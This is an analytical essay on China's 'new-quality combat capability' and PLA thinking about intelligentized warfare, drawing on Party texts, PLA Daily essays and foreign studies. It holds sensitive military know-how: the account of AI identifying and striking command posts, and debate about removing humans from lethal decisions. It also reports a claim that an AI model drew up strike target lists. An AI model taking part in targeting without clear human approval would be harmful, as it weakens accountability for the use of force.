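# China's "new-quality combat capability" and the PLA's ideas of intelligentized warfare

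## What the term means and how Party leaders have used it

"New-quality combat capability" (新质战斗力) is the Chinese Communist Party's name for military power that comes from emerging technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI) and unmanned systems, and from new ways of fighting with them. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, made the term prominent in a March 2024 speech, though Chinese military writers had used it since at least 2015. The related term "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争) refers to the form of war that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects AI to bring about.

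The PLA is the army of the Party, not of the Chinese state. Xi oversees it as chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC), a Party body (Hope 2024, *New Quality Combat Forces*). This is one reason the Party's wording matters. Once Xi or the Party's Central Committee adopts a phrase, editors, officers and military academics repeat it word for word. Outsiders can learn a good deal from the wording about what the leadership is asking for, but very little about what any unit can do.

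### Three modernizations at once

PLA writers describe their military's modernization in terms of mechanization (engines, armour, ships and aircraft), informatization (the networks, sensors and data links that connect them) and intelligentization (AI).

The wording reflects a changing official view of war, which the Japanese defence researcher Yatsuzuka (八塚, 2019) traces from leader to leader in *中国の国防白書 2019 と智能化戦争*. Mao Zedong planned to lure a stronger enemy deep into territory the Party held and wear it down there. Deng Xiaoping moved the defence outward, beyond the border. Jiang Zemin's generals studied the American victory in the Gulf War and prepared for "local war under high-tech conditions", and under Hu Jintao the formula became local war under informatized conditions. In its 2015 defence white paper, the government said that war was moving faster towards an informatized form. It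 kept that clause in the next white paper, of July 2019, and added that the first signs of intelligentized warfare were visible.

PLA writers now argue for pursuing mechanization, informatization and intelligentization in parallel rather than one after another. Takagi's *Xi Jinping's Vision for Artificial Intelligence in the PLA* compares Xi's statements at two Party congresses. In 2017 Xi said that the PLA would basically achieve mechanization by 2020 and make great progress in informatization. In October 2022 he called for the integrated development of all three. Takagi infers that parts of the force are still not mechanized, but does not think this rules out success. He notes that in 1940 Germany beat France in 42 days with an army that mostly walked or used horses, though this example shows only that a partly modern army can win. The state's five-year plan of March 2026 still calls for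 faster integration of the three.

### The Chinese words and their English versions

In the Chinese term, 新质战斗力, 新 means "new" and 质 means "quality", in the sense of kind rather than excellence. 质 also appears in the Marxist term for qualitative change. 战斗 is "combat" and 力 is "force" or "power", and together they form 战斗力, an everyday military word for how well an army can fight. The whole term could fairly be paraphrased as "fighting power of a new kind".

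The term has no standard English translation. In *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization*, an article from the end of 2025, Hope chooses "forces" as the closest to the Chinese and notes that Beijing prefers something nearer to "new combat capabilities", which drops "quality". The state newspaper China Daily has used "new-type combat power". *Xi Jinping Sees AI, Unmanned Tech Boosting Military's Capabilities*, by Voice of America reporter Yang (2024), used "new quality combat capabilities".

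The translation "forces" will make English readers think of units, for which the Party has a different phrase, "new-domain, new-quality forces" (新域新质作战力量), meaning the formations and equipment for space, cyberspace, the deep sea and unmanned operations. An older and vaguer label is "new-type combat forces" (新型作战力量). The phrases are easily confused in translation. In the 2024 article, Hope describes Xi as calling in 2019 for strengthening new quality combat forces and increasing their proportion. In Chinese, Xi asked for stronger *new-type combat forces*, which the army has to build, and a larger share of *new-quality combat capability*, which the army should gain from them.

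### What the definitions include

The earliest widely circulated definition, from an article in Party and state media of 29 November 2015, is "system combat capability based on information systems". On this view, fighting power lies more in the connections among sensors, commanders and weapons than in any single tank or aircraft. The definition dates from the age of informatized warfare and does not include AI. Usage at the time was also loose. Hope cites a 2015 article in the newspaper *Study Times* that applied the "new-quality" label to special operations, cyber operations and electronic countermeasures, and a 2017 headline in PLA Daily, the CMC's newspaper, that applied it to an army air assault brigade.

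Two PLA Daily articles from 2024 changed the emphasis. On 2 May the paper explained "quality" as informatized, intelligent and precise combat capability, which added intelligence to the earlier list. On 27 June it defined the whole term as, in Hope's translation, a "novel form of combat capability" that an army builds from emerging technology and ideas about how to conduct operations. The June definition names no particular technology. It also sets a goal that has no end point, because some technology will always be emerging, whereas an army could in principle meet the 2015 goal by completing its network.

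The older definition remained in use, though. On 1 August 2025, the PLA's anniversary, the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, published *充分认识新质战斗力的军事革命意义* (2025), a long theoretical essay on the concept's significance for the revolution in military affairs. The essay, which Beijing Normal University's *理论学习周报* (2025) reprinted, combines the two definitions. It describes new-quality combat capability as relying on emerging technology and advanced operational concepts, and also as system combat capability based on information systems. It defines "new" as a sudden change in technology and "quality" as a change in the structure of combat capability. It adds data, algorithms and cross-domain elements to the traditional elements of people, weapons and the arrangement of forces. Its list of technologies includes AI, quantum information, hypersonics, directed energy and biology.

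Hope judged in 2024 that the concept had been reasonably stable for a decade. That seems right for its core, the networked system, but less so for what else the term covers. Ying-Yu Lin, a Taiwanese scholar, told Yang that China "cannot clearly point out what its new quality combat capabilities are". The term covers things as different as an air assault brigade and quantum information, so it gives a procurement officer little help in deciding what falls outside it.

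### From 2013 to the speech of March 2024

The phrase was in use years before March 2024, when press reports treated it as a new buzzword from that month's meeting of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The *South China Morning Post* wrongly reported that the minister of public security was the first to use it, in January 2024. Besides the examples from 2015 and 2017, Hope found that the political commissar of the 81st Group Army used it in March 2018, and that it appeared in a March 2019 PLA Daily profile of a military scientist who worked on AI for weapons.

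Xi's own use of the term dates from 4 January 2019, at a CMC conference on military work. Hardly anyone reading in English could have noticed it, because the official translation, Xi (2021), *Be Combat Ready Under the New Conditions*, tells the army to "develop new combat forces and create new combat capabilities", which sounds like ordinary exhortation. The 2025 People's Daily essay says Xi formally proposed the concept in that speech. It cites as a forerunner a 2013 remark in which Xi wanted old equipment cut by a deadline to make room for new-type forces. It also records a visit to the air force's aviation university in the summer of 2020, when Xi asked for faster "incubation" of new-quality combat capability. The essay presents the concept as Xi's original idea and omits the 2015 article, although it repeats that article's definition character for character.

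Xi took up the term "new-quality combat capability" in 2019, though some accounts give the date as October 2022. Those accounts refer to a different phrase, from his report to the Party congress that month, which called for a larger proportion of new-domain, new-quality *forces*, meaning units and equipment. The official English, which Takagi quotes, reads "new-domain forces with new combat capabilities". The English text of the 2019 speech also uses "new combat capabilities", so readers need the Chinese to tell the two terms apart. The white paper of July 2019 uses another similar term, 新质作战能力, roughly "new-quality operational capability", and Hope leaves open whether its drafters meant the same thing.

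Xi's speech of 7 March 2024 therefore used an existing term, but newly paired it with the economy. He was addressing the military and armed police delegates to the legislature on "strategic capabilities in emerging areas", including the sea and space. Six delegates had spoken before him, on subjects including cyber defence, the use of AI and unmanned forces. According to the state news agency's report, *强化使命担当 深化改革创新 全面提升新兴领域战略能力* (Zhang and Mei, 2024), Xi then asked for the "efficient integration" and "two-way pull" of new-quality combat capability and new quality productive forces.

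### How economy and army are to pull each other

"New quality productive forces" (新质生产力), which builds on Marx's term "productive forces", is the newer of the two phrases. Xi first used it in September 2023, on a tour of the northern province of Heilongjiang, and defined it on 31 January 2024 before the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group. *加快发展新质生产力 扎实推进高质量发展* (2024), on the Party's study platform Xuexi Qiangguo, reports his definition as an advanced form of productive forces in which innovation leads and the economy leaves its traditional path of growth. It results from technological breakthroughs, new ways of allocating the factors of production and industrial upgrading. Because the military phrase came first, Hope wonders whether military thinking influenced economic policy.

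The economy's contribution to the army is easy to follow, because advanced industry pays for weapons, makes them, and trains the people who can use them. The People's Daily essay cites Friedrich Engels, who argued that victory by force depends on arms production, which depends on production as a whole. In the other direction, military demand is supposed to advance science, and a stronger army is supposed to protect the economy that supports it. The argument for this second effect is weaker. The essay cites Engels's remark that a technical need in society advances science more than ten universities do, but this doesn't show whether military demand advances science more than civilian demand does.

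Xi's speech was more practical. According to the report as printed in another newspaper, the need to supply new-quality combat capability faster should drive reform of the defence industry. Xi wanted common standards and quick ways to turn advanced technology into equipment. He also called for "growth poles" for new-quality productive forces and new-quality combat capability, using a term from regional economics for places or sectors that stimulate growth in the rest of the economy.

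All this is part of a larger policy, the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities" (一体化国家战略体系和能力). Official English sources word the name slightly differently, as in Xinhua's *Xi stresses enhancing integrated national strategies, strategic capabilities* (2023). Xi explained the policy to military delegates on 8 March 2023, in remarks collected in *习近平论强军兴军*. He said that, under central Party leadership, China should combine its strategic planning, its resources and its use of strategic forces across all fields to get the greatest national strength from them.

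The earlier name for much of this was military-civil fusion (军民融合), for which Xi set up a commission in 2017. Hope reports that Liza Tobin, Addis Goldman and Katherine Kurata found the newer phrase has largely replaced it, and observes that "military-civil fusion" appears neither in the five-year plan for 2021–25 nor in the Party's proposals for the next one. It is less clear that the substance has changed along with the name. The relevant chapter of the 2026 plan covers shared civil and military standards, defence requirements in big infrastructure projects, and "green channels" to bring civilian technology into the army faster. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang still calls this the military-civil fusion section, with good reason. Tang takes the green channels as a sign that many civilian firms still cannot get into military programmes, years after the leadership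 opened these programmes to them on paper.

### The plan for 2026–30 and the rise of "advanced"

A Chinese five-year plan appears in two versions. The Central Committee issues Recommendations, which for the 15th plan came out on 28 October 2025, and the legislature approves an Outline the following March. Marcrum (2026), in *Decoding China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, finds that the Outline is twice as long as the Recommendations, that much of it copies them word for word, and that ministries and provinces then write their own plans to fit the Outline. The plan's wording therefore carries more weight than that of any newspaper essay.

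In October 2025 the Central Committee called for faster building of "advanced combat capability" (先进战斗力), and commentators have since disagreed about how this relates to "new-quality" capability. Hope found articles that treat the two as essentially the same, and others that treat new-quality capability as the representative form of advanced capability. According to a People's Daily article of 17 November 2025, new-quality capability "leads and supports" advanced capability, which also includes how well the army uses what it has. Zhang Youxia, then a vice-chair of the CMC, treated new-quality capability as part of advanced capability, writing that month that building the latter includes achieving breakthroughs in the former.

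The Outline, which the government published on 13 March 2026, fits Zhang's version best. Its section headed "Accelerate the building of advanced combat capability" covers nuclear and other strategic deterrence, logistics, recruitment, military theory, realistic training and the upgrading of traditional forces. It includes new-domain, new-quality forces, which the drafters want at scale, ready for combat and joined into a system. They also ask for unmanned and intelligent forces, the means to counter an enemy's, and an "intelligentized military system" (智能化军事体系). Tang counts the unmanned and intelligent forces, the upgrading of traditional forces, the attention to data and the intelligentized system among the items new to five-year plans under Xi. Nishanth P, in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, reads the military part of the plan as giving priority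 to that shift. Tang is warier, because so much of the rest repeats earlier plans, which suggests that those plans did not achieve their goals.

The term "new-quality combat capability" itself appears only once in the plan's two defence chapters. It is in the second of these, on the national strategic system, in the formula about the two-way pull between this capability and productive forces.

Later texts show the same pattern. Wang and Kang's survey of the army's progress, *我军战斗力建设迈出新步伐展现新气象* (2026), published in PLA Daily on 5 June, uses "advanced combat capability" and never "new-quality combat capability". Its evidence includes carrier aircraft, a new tank and joint training as well as unmanned equipment. On 30 July Xi led a Politburo study session on military modernization. Xinhua's Chinese report, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), uses neither phrase. It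 describes plain "combat capability" as the test of modernization and the integrated national strategic system as the path the army must take, and it reports a call for more military use of unmanned and intelligent technology.

"Advanced combat capability" is the leading phrase in late 2026, mainly because it heads the relevant section of a plan that runs to 2030. The older term is still used for the technological part and in the economic formula.

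The March plan includes the phrase "build an intelligentized military system". In the July report, Xi called for *gradually* building one, and the adverb also appears in the official English version, Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). It may be no more than a speechwriter's habit, but neither text gives a date by which the system should exist.

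## How Chinese military writers expect intelligentized warfare to work

The five-year plan calls for an intelligentized military system but does not explain how one would win a war. Officers and military academics try to explain this in essays, mostly in PLA Daily, which usually gives the writers' names but not their posts. Lim (2026) notes in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that nothing appears in the newspaper without official authorisation. The essays therefore show what writers are allowed to argue in public, but they are not doctrine, and the writers don't all agree.

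### Why speed should disable a whole network

PLA writers describe modern war as systems confrontation (体系对抗). Each side fights as one network of sensors, command posts, weapons and supply lines, and a side loses when its network stops working, even if it still has plenty of ships and aircraft.

They combine this with the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) cycle, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised. A fighter sees something, makes sense of it, chooses a response and carries it out, then starts again. Whoever completes the cycle faster keeps changing the situation before the opponent has understood it. In *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, a PLA Daily essay of 12 November on how combat systems become intelligentized, Sheng, Liang and Song (2026) write that informatized forces can already collect and share huge amounts of data. They think the people who process the data are now the bottleneck, and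 that AI should relieve it.

The fullest account of how speed disables a network is in He, Xu and Liu (2026), *智能化手段重塑指挥节点击破逻辑*, a PLA Daily essay of 28 July about destroying command nodes. Camouflage can hide a command post's physical features, but the post also gives off signals and behaves in characteristic ways. Its messages follow certain paths, its transmissions have a certain strength, and its decisions come at a certain rhythm. The writers expect a learning model to combine many such weak clues into a probable identification. Even a post that stays silent most of the time would reveal itself when it communicates.

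The attacker then has to strike before the post moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a command post moves every 40 minutes, that sensors take 15 minutes to find it and that a missile takes 10 to arrive. That leaves 15 minutes to decide. If three officers each take 10 minutes, one after another, the decision takes 30 minutes and the missile arrives after the post has moved. If they work in parallel, it takes 10. He Yang and colleagues propose this change from serial to parallel decisions, with algorithms assigning targets and planning routes. They also want commanders to be able to adjust the strike after launch as new information about the target comes in.

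The last step is to damage the command post, and the writers care more about stopping it from passing information, making decisions and sending orders than about flattening it. A small, accurate weapon that destroys the right component could be as effective as a heavy one, because the failure spreads through the forces that depend on the post.

This approach works best against an enemy that relies on a few critical nodes. But He Yang and colleagues themselves say that command posts are becoming dispersed and mobile, and that the defender's algorithms will learn from each attack. An enemy could also build decoys that imitate a headquarters' pattern of activity as well as its appearance. The writers propose rehearsing attack and defence continuously in detailed simulations, though this would help only as far as the simulated enemy resembles the real one.

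"Multi-domain precision warfare" (多域精确战) is an operational concept based on this reasoning. According to the US Defense Department's 2022 report on China's military, the PLA began discussing it in 2021. Commanders would use big data and AI to find weak points in an enemy's network of forces, then combine forces from several domains to strike those points precisely. In an attack on a command post, for example, satellites might detect its transmissions, cyber units might block its backup links, and a missile might destroy its communications.

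Some PLA Daily writers doubt that better data brings this much clarity. In *辩证看待精确指挥* (2026), Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao warn that too much information may create new kinds of fog, and that a commander who waits for a complete picture will miss the chance to act. They also argue that speed should suit the pace of the whole operation, since a fast strike achieves little if reconnaissance or supply can't keep up. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), an essay of 5 November, goes further and argues that even with AI, uncertainty remains at every link in the chain and has become harder to see.

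### Three shifts in how forces fight

Sheng and colleagues describe three changes in how a military works once AI runs through it.

Chinese military writers expect a shift from fixed to continuously updated capability. A traditional force's strength is largely set by its equipment and training when the war begins. The writers expect an intelligentized force to keep improving its algorithms with data from the fighting, so that "offline evolution" in peacetime leads into "online evolution" in wartime. They conclude that a long war favours the side that learns faster. This assumes good data from the battlefield, which an enemy will try to prevent that side from getting.

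Another shift is from central control to delegated rules. In a command tree, reports go up level by level and orders come down the same way. The writers want commanders to do more of their work beforehand, by setting rules of engagement, limits of authority and ways of cooperating. Many "micro decision centres" would then sense, decide and act in parallel within those rules. Such a force would be faster and should survive the loss of its headquarters, which makes it a sensible answer to the kind of attack He Yang and colleagues propose.

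The remaining change is from human control to what the writers call human-machine symbiosis. Machines take over data processing and dangerous missions, while people concentrate on strategy, risk and ethics. People start "in the loop", approving each action, then move "on the loop", where they supervise and can intervene. The writers say people may eventually be "out of the loop", designing the rules and acting as final judge.

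Chinese military writers expect intelligentized warfare to develop in stages. At first the military adds AI to its existing structure to make parts of it more efficient, while collecting data, testing the technology and building trust between people and machines. The old structure then becomes an obstacle, and once the use of AI passes a critical point, the military reorganises around it, with fewer levels of command, mixed groupings from several domains and partial autonomy. In the last stage the system senses, decides, cooperates and evolves by itself. The writers insist that this does not simply mean removing people, and they say that more autonomy requires more rules and supervision.

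The essay gives no dates for the stages. It also does not say where the critical point lies or how an officer would know that the army had passed it, so readers cannot use the scheme to measure the PLA's progress. The order of the stages still shows that the writers do not expect much from adding AI to the existing hierarchy and that they treat the reorganisation as the real change.

### The risks, in 2020 and in 2026

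Sheng and colleagues attach a remedy to each of the dangers they foresee, and the remedies sometimes undo the advantages.

The first danger is that AI models are opaque. Even the developers cannot fully explain how a model reaches its answer, so a mistake may go unnoticed and it may be unclear who is responsible for it. The essay proposes testing systems throughout their lives and requiring them to pass stability tests before use. It also calls for traceable designs, human checkpoints in the decision chain, and an automatic handover to people when the system's confidence is low. The handover would miss the worst cases, in which a model is confident but wrong, and the checkpoints would bring back some of the delay that AI was supposed to remove. Testing before use also conflicts with "online evolution", because a model that has learnt from recent fighting differs somewhat from the one that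 passed the tests. The essay does not discuss this conflict.

A tightly connected force is also fragile, because poisoned data, a cyberattack or a deceived sensor can cause a failure that automated decisions then spread. The writers want to connect the force as a mesh rather than a line, let any platform call on functions such as sensing and striking, and use a monitoring system to isolate faults. A mesh protects well against the loss of single nodes, but much less well if every node runs the same corrupted model.

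The last danger is an arms race that ends in loss of control. The writers say that AI spreads easily and that highly autonomous offensive weapons may lower the threshold for conflict and make miscalculation more likely. They call for final human control, international governance with wide participation, and red lines for military use. This is the vaguest of the remedies and the only one that depends on other countries. The same essay lists competition among the major powers as a reason to develop military AI faster.

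In a short PLA Daily piece of May 2020, *管控好智能化风险*, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei explained why such a race is hard to leave. No great power dares fall behind, so each adopts systems it knows to be unreliable. They called this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's sensible choice leaves both worse off.

They listed five risks: arms racing, unreliability, autonomy, a growing variety of weapons, and proliferation. Most of these reappear in the 2026 essay. Both essays mention poisoned data, a lower threshold for war and the easy spread of AI. The earlier essay focuses more on how a war might begin. It describes a fully automated battlefield on which AI identifies targets, from missile silos to aircraft carriers, within moments. Each side would then be tempted to strike first, because the other would have so little time to respond. It also warns that an enemy could mistake an unmanned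 vehicle on reconnaissance for an attack, and that terrorists could use unmanned equipment.

By 2026 the concerns are closer to an engineer's: why a model gave an answer, how a fault spreads, and when a person should take over. Two essays by different writers can't show that the PLA as a whole has changed its views, but the later one reads as if its writers expect the military to use these systems soon.

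Neither essay mentions false reports from the PLA's own units, although a decision system that relies on readiness reports would learn from those too. Lim searched years of PLA Daily articles for any link between political pressure to misreport and the data used in military AI, and found none.

### Scale, testing and the price of a drone

The essays discussed so far are largely abstract. Long, Yin and Sun (2026) draw more on recent wars in *军营理论热点怎么看2026丨怎么看加快先进战斗力建设*, a PLA Daily article of 12 October in a series that explains current theory to the troops. They write about advanced combat capability, but are most concrete about new-domain, new-quality forces, for which they call for scale, readiness for real combat, and integration.

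The writers want scale because a few new weapons can demonstrate a technology but not decide a war. To show that others agree, they cite the US Space Force's expectation that it might double in size within ten years. They want testing because peacetime development tends to drift from what fighting requires, so they call for training against an opponent and according to actual war plans. They want integration because the PLA is used to building separate platforms and units. Their example is a formation of a stealth drone, a stealth fighter and an electronic warfare aircraft, in which one aircraft's jamming helps the others get through enemy defences.

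They claim that unmanned systems have carried out about 80% of fire strikes in Ukraine, but they name no source, and the figure does not measure how much damage those strikes caused. They take two lessons from the conflict of the United States and Israel with Iran. The first is that American forces used Claude, an AI model from the company Anthropic, to combine satellite images, drone video and radar signals, draw up target lists and plan strikes. The writers say Claude played the key part of a "decision-maker" (the quotation marks are theirs), but they do not say who approved the targets on its lists.

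The second lesson is that defending against drones can cost far more than attacking with them. According to Long and colleagues, an Iranian Shahed-136 drone costs $20,000 to $50,000, and a Patriot interceptor missile costs up to $4 million. At that top price, a defender who fires one Patriot at each drone spends 80 to 200 times as much as the attacker.

The figure assumes that the defender fires a Patriot missile at every drone. Some drones crash, get lost or are jammed before anyone needs to fire a missile at them. If the defender fires a Patriot at only one in four, the attacker spends $80,000 to $200,000 for every missile used, and the ratio falls to between 20 and 50 to one. A defender can also use guns, jammers or small interceptor drones. If these cost, say, $40,000 for each drone they bring down, the two sides spend similar amounts.

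The value of what the missile protects also matters. If a drone has an even chance of destroying a $100 million radar, the expected loss without a defence is $50 million, so a $4 million missile that would probably prevent that loss is well worth its cost.

The ratio also leaves out other factors that make the defender's position worse. Defenders often fire two missiles at one target, which doubles the cost. Interceptors also take a long time to make, and one fired at a cheap drone can't be used later against a ballistic missile. A defender with plenty of money may still run out of interceptors, which seems more worrying than the price. Long and colleagues say that the drones repeatedly got through and hit their targets, but they give no hit rates.

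The lesson is also less reassuring for the PLA than these writers suggest. The side that sends the cheap weapon has the advantage, and in a war over Taiwan the PLA would have many expensive ships to protect.

### Who stays in the loop

In December 2025, scholars from the Academy of Military Science and the Nanjing Political Academy wrote in PLA Daily that decision-making was moving from "carbon-based" to "silicon-based", and even towards a "human-out-of-the-loop" model. Hope, who quotes the essay, reports that they also wanted algorithms at every stage of the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to destroying it. But they warned that reliance on some technologies could be hard to reverse. Sheng and colleagues treat "out of the loop" as a possible end point.

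In the PLA Daily articles Lim examined, the far more common view is that AI sorts information and drafts options, and the commander decides. The usual reason given is that someone has to answer for a decision to use force, and an algorithm cannot. Long and colleagues add that a drone is not really unmanned, because people have only moved to the rear and put their intelligence into the weapon.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "human control" can refer to different decisions. A commander may choose the war aims, write the rules of engagement and be able to call off the operation, yet have no say in whether a particular drone hits a particular truck. Sheng and colleagues rely on this distinction when they put people out of the loop but keep them as the final judges. They don't explain how a person can overrule a decision that is made faster than anyone can read it.

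Xi's diplomatic statements do not settle this either. At the White House in September 2026, he urged that AI remain "under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026), and the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi again called for both countries to keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

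The US side is the source for the specifically military commitment. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Even if both governments accept Bessent's version, "involved" is a weak requirement, since it covers both an officer who approves each shot and one who wrote the rules a month earlier. The statements do rule out a government openly endorsing war without people, but they don't specify where a weapon's design should require human approval.

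### Delegated rules and central command

Western armies have a tradition of mission command, in which a superior sets the aim and lets subordinates choose the means. In a study for the American research organisation RAND, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) review Chinese military writing and find that some PLA researchers want the PLA to adopt mission command, because they expect faster war and large volumes of data to overwhelm commanders at the top. But the Party prefers central command because it wants political control.

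Recent PLA Daily essays suggest ways to combine central control with subordinates' initiative. Zhu and Cai warn commanders against getting lost in details and stifling that initiative, and recommend a balance that depends on the mission and the subordinates' ability. An essay of 18 October on "flexible command", *善于向"柔性指挥"要战斗力* (2026), proposes that authority shift as a battle develops, provided that command remains centralised and unified. The Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* also describes a PLA emphasis on front-line commanders planning for themselves how to reach the goals their superiors set.

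Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues describe three possible futures. If the Party came to trust its officers, the PLA would decide faster and better survive attacks on its headquarters, which might make the leadership readier to use force. If senior leaders accepted the idea but middle-ranking commanders did not trust their subordinates, practice would vary between units, some senior officers would skip levels to give orders directly, and some units might exceed their authority in a crisis. If nothing changed, decisions would stay slow. The researchers expect adoption to be uneven and incomplete. In all three cases, the division of authority between Party and military would slow decisions, and the habit of micromanagement might leave units with autonomy in name only.

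The delegation that Sheng and colleagues propose may suit the Party better than mission command does. A machine following rules from headquarters has much less room to interpret its orders, improvise or disobey than a colonel given a mission, so headquarters can give it authority without having to trust anyone at lower levels. Flatter organisation can also keep control at the top. In *提升智能化条件下战略管理质效*, a November 2026 essay on managing the military's development and resources, Xia Wenxiang and Gao Youbin propose removing surplus levels and creating a fast channel from strategic decisions to execution at the bottom. Such a channel could give lower levels more freedom, or it could let senior leaders control them directly.

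This works only while the rules fit the situation. If the enemy does something the drafters did not foresee and the links to headquarters are down, somebody on the spot has to change the rules, or the machines will go on applying the wrong ones. And if the machines keep learning during the war, as Sheng and colleagues also want, their behaviour may drift from what headquarters intended. The Party would then have to let either its officers or its software make a decision it has so far kept for itself.

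## What foreign studies of Chinese military writing have found

Individual PLA essays can support almost any view of the Chinese military, so several foreign researchers have read them in bulk. The earlier studies mostly examined what Chinese writers expected future war to look like. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) did this for CNA, an American research organisation. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, described a debate about officers and AI coming to share command decisions. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, noted that the PLA had not adopted a definition of intelligentization, and that one writer expected Star Wars to "become a reality".

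Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) read officers and defence engineers as well as leaders, because high-level plans are a poor guide to what anyone builds. Reading more widely helped them find complaints.

### Obstacles, as Chinese experts described them in 2020–22

For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) searched a Chinese database of academic papers for articles from 2020 to 2022 on AI and weapons, deterrence or strategic stability, and read the 130 relevant ones in full. The study concentrates on 59 that discuss obstacles. People in the PLA or at its universities and academies wrote 20 of these, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at other universities wrote 12. Of the remaining 11, eight give no affiliation.

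Data is the most basic problem they raise. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy say that some military data is still on paper, so other parts of the PLA can't train their systems on it. China has also not fought a war for over four decades. Exercises supply some data, but they lack the scale and intensity of combat, and a model trained on them may behave differently in a real battle. Even a war would not fully solve this, because radar images used for training must be labeled as showing a launcher or a decoy, and on a confused battlefield perhaps nobody could tell which it was.

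There are many kinds of Chinese sensors, but one author judges them well below the best foreign ones in quality. Communications are another concern. Drones produce more and more video, but their links can't carry it all in real time, so much of it stays on the aircraft. Drones in a swarm have to exchange data constantly, which is harder than linking one drone to its operator. Long-range links under water may be impossible.

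Some of the writers propose giving machines more autonomy so that they depend less on these links, but this makes them harder to test and trust. The writers point out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and that the PLA lacks agreed standards for testing them. They worry that soldiers won't trust a system whose reasoning they can't follow, that an enemy could corrupt its training data, and that a mistake could start or escalate a war.

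Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead in military AI. Writers from a laboratory at Tsinghua University described China's military AI as "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers, though Bresnick thinks this may be an overstatement. The articles date from 2020–22. Most came out before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, and the sample ends a month after the release of ChatGPT.

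Because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick treats a recommendation to develop some technology as a sign that the PLA is weak in it. This is sensible but debatable, since a researcher who wants funding has a reason to describe a gap that the research would fill. The author who was so critical of Chinese sensors may well be right, but he was vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance and wanted the state to fund sensor companies.

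### PLA Daily in 2023

Colonel Koichiro Takagi of the Japanese army used a narrower and more official source, PLA Daily. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, published in the American journal Joint Force Quarterly, Takagi (2025) examined all of the newspaper's roughly 370 articles on military theory from 2023. Of these, 132 mentioned intelligentization or the military use of AI.

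Takagi finds four main areas where the writers expect AI to matter. Forty articles deal with military decisions, 27 with unmanned weapons, 14 with "cognitive domain operations" (influencing what people think and feel, for example with tailored disinformation) and 10 with understanding the battlefield situation. These add up to 91, so at least 41 of the 132 articles fall outside the four areas. Some of those cover training, logistics or weapons development.

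Some of the articles on decisions make ambitious predictions that language models will first help commanders by drawing on past wars, then write reconnaissance and firing plans, and finally run the whole process from planning to combat. One argument is that if AI can beat more than 90 percent of candidates in the US bar exam, it may surpass most commanders too. Another cites AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go by learning only from games against itself. But Go has fixed rules, and both players see the whole board. Other writers in the same newspaper explain that war is harder because reconnaissance data arrives without labels, the enemy falsifies some of it, and a model that learns from it may learn the wrong things.

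The articles also discuss dangers raised in Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei's 2020 essay, such as unreliable weapons and accidental war, and warn that fighting might move faster than political leaders can follow. Some writers want to keep a human in the loop because AI has no ethics and doesn't understand the laws of war.

The writers' main argument for going ahead is that first-class armies design wars while second-class armies respond to them. They also argue that a large enough model may develop abilities that smaller ones lack, which makes today's limits a poor guide to what later models could do. Many current problems, in their view, will stop mattering, as London's apparently insoluble manure problem did when cars replaced the city's 300,000 horses.

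Takagi concludes that the PLA is deeply aware of AI's limits and knows that its reforms may rest on an overestimate of the technology. The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. PLA Daily printed both enthusiasts and sceptics, often in different articles, but this doesn't show that the people planning the reforms share the sceptics' doubts. Takagi does show that the newspaper's editors allowed those doubts into print, so Chinese writers have not overlooked the problems.

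Takagi and Bresnick notice that the Chinese worries resemble American ones. This may be because both militaries face the same problems, but Chinese writers also read foreign research. Morris and Gao (2025), in *PLA Watch #1*, a newsletter from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, describe a PLA Daily article which warns that artificial general intelligence could make unintended escalation more likely. The article cites a Cornell University study in which AI models playing wargames escalated to nuclear use. Other PLA-affiliated researchers, who are more hopeful about AI and deterrence, borrow from Western deterrence scholars. A concern in a Chinese essay may therefore reflect its author's reading rather than problems PLA engineers have run into.

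The two studies also disagree about whether the 2017 Party congress mentioned intelligentization. Takagi writes that it did not, but Bresnick cites Xi's speech there, which called on the PLA to speed up intelligentization.

### What the writing of 2024 and 2025 adds

For their RAND study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 items from January 2024 to July 2025. The items came from 16 academic journals and from news media such as PLA Daily and state television. Much of this material is engineering: recognising radar jamming, tracking ships, planning the paths of drones in a swarm and predicting what an enemy drone intends to do. Most of it aims to speed up the kill chain.

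Wang and colleagues found that Chinese media describe actual units using AI for logistics, for example to manage warehouses. But on faster decisions and cooperation among many AI-controlled machines, they found only conceptual discussion and no evidence of practical use. They do mention a state television programme from January 2026, after the main period they studied, which reported that researchers were testing swarm software on real drones and that one operator could control more than 200. Such tests go well beyond conceptual discussion but are still some way from use in fielded units.

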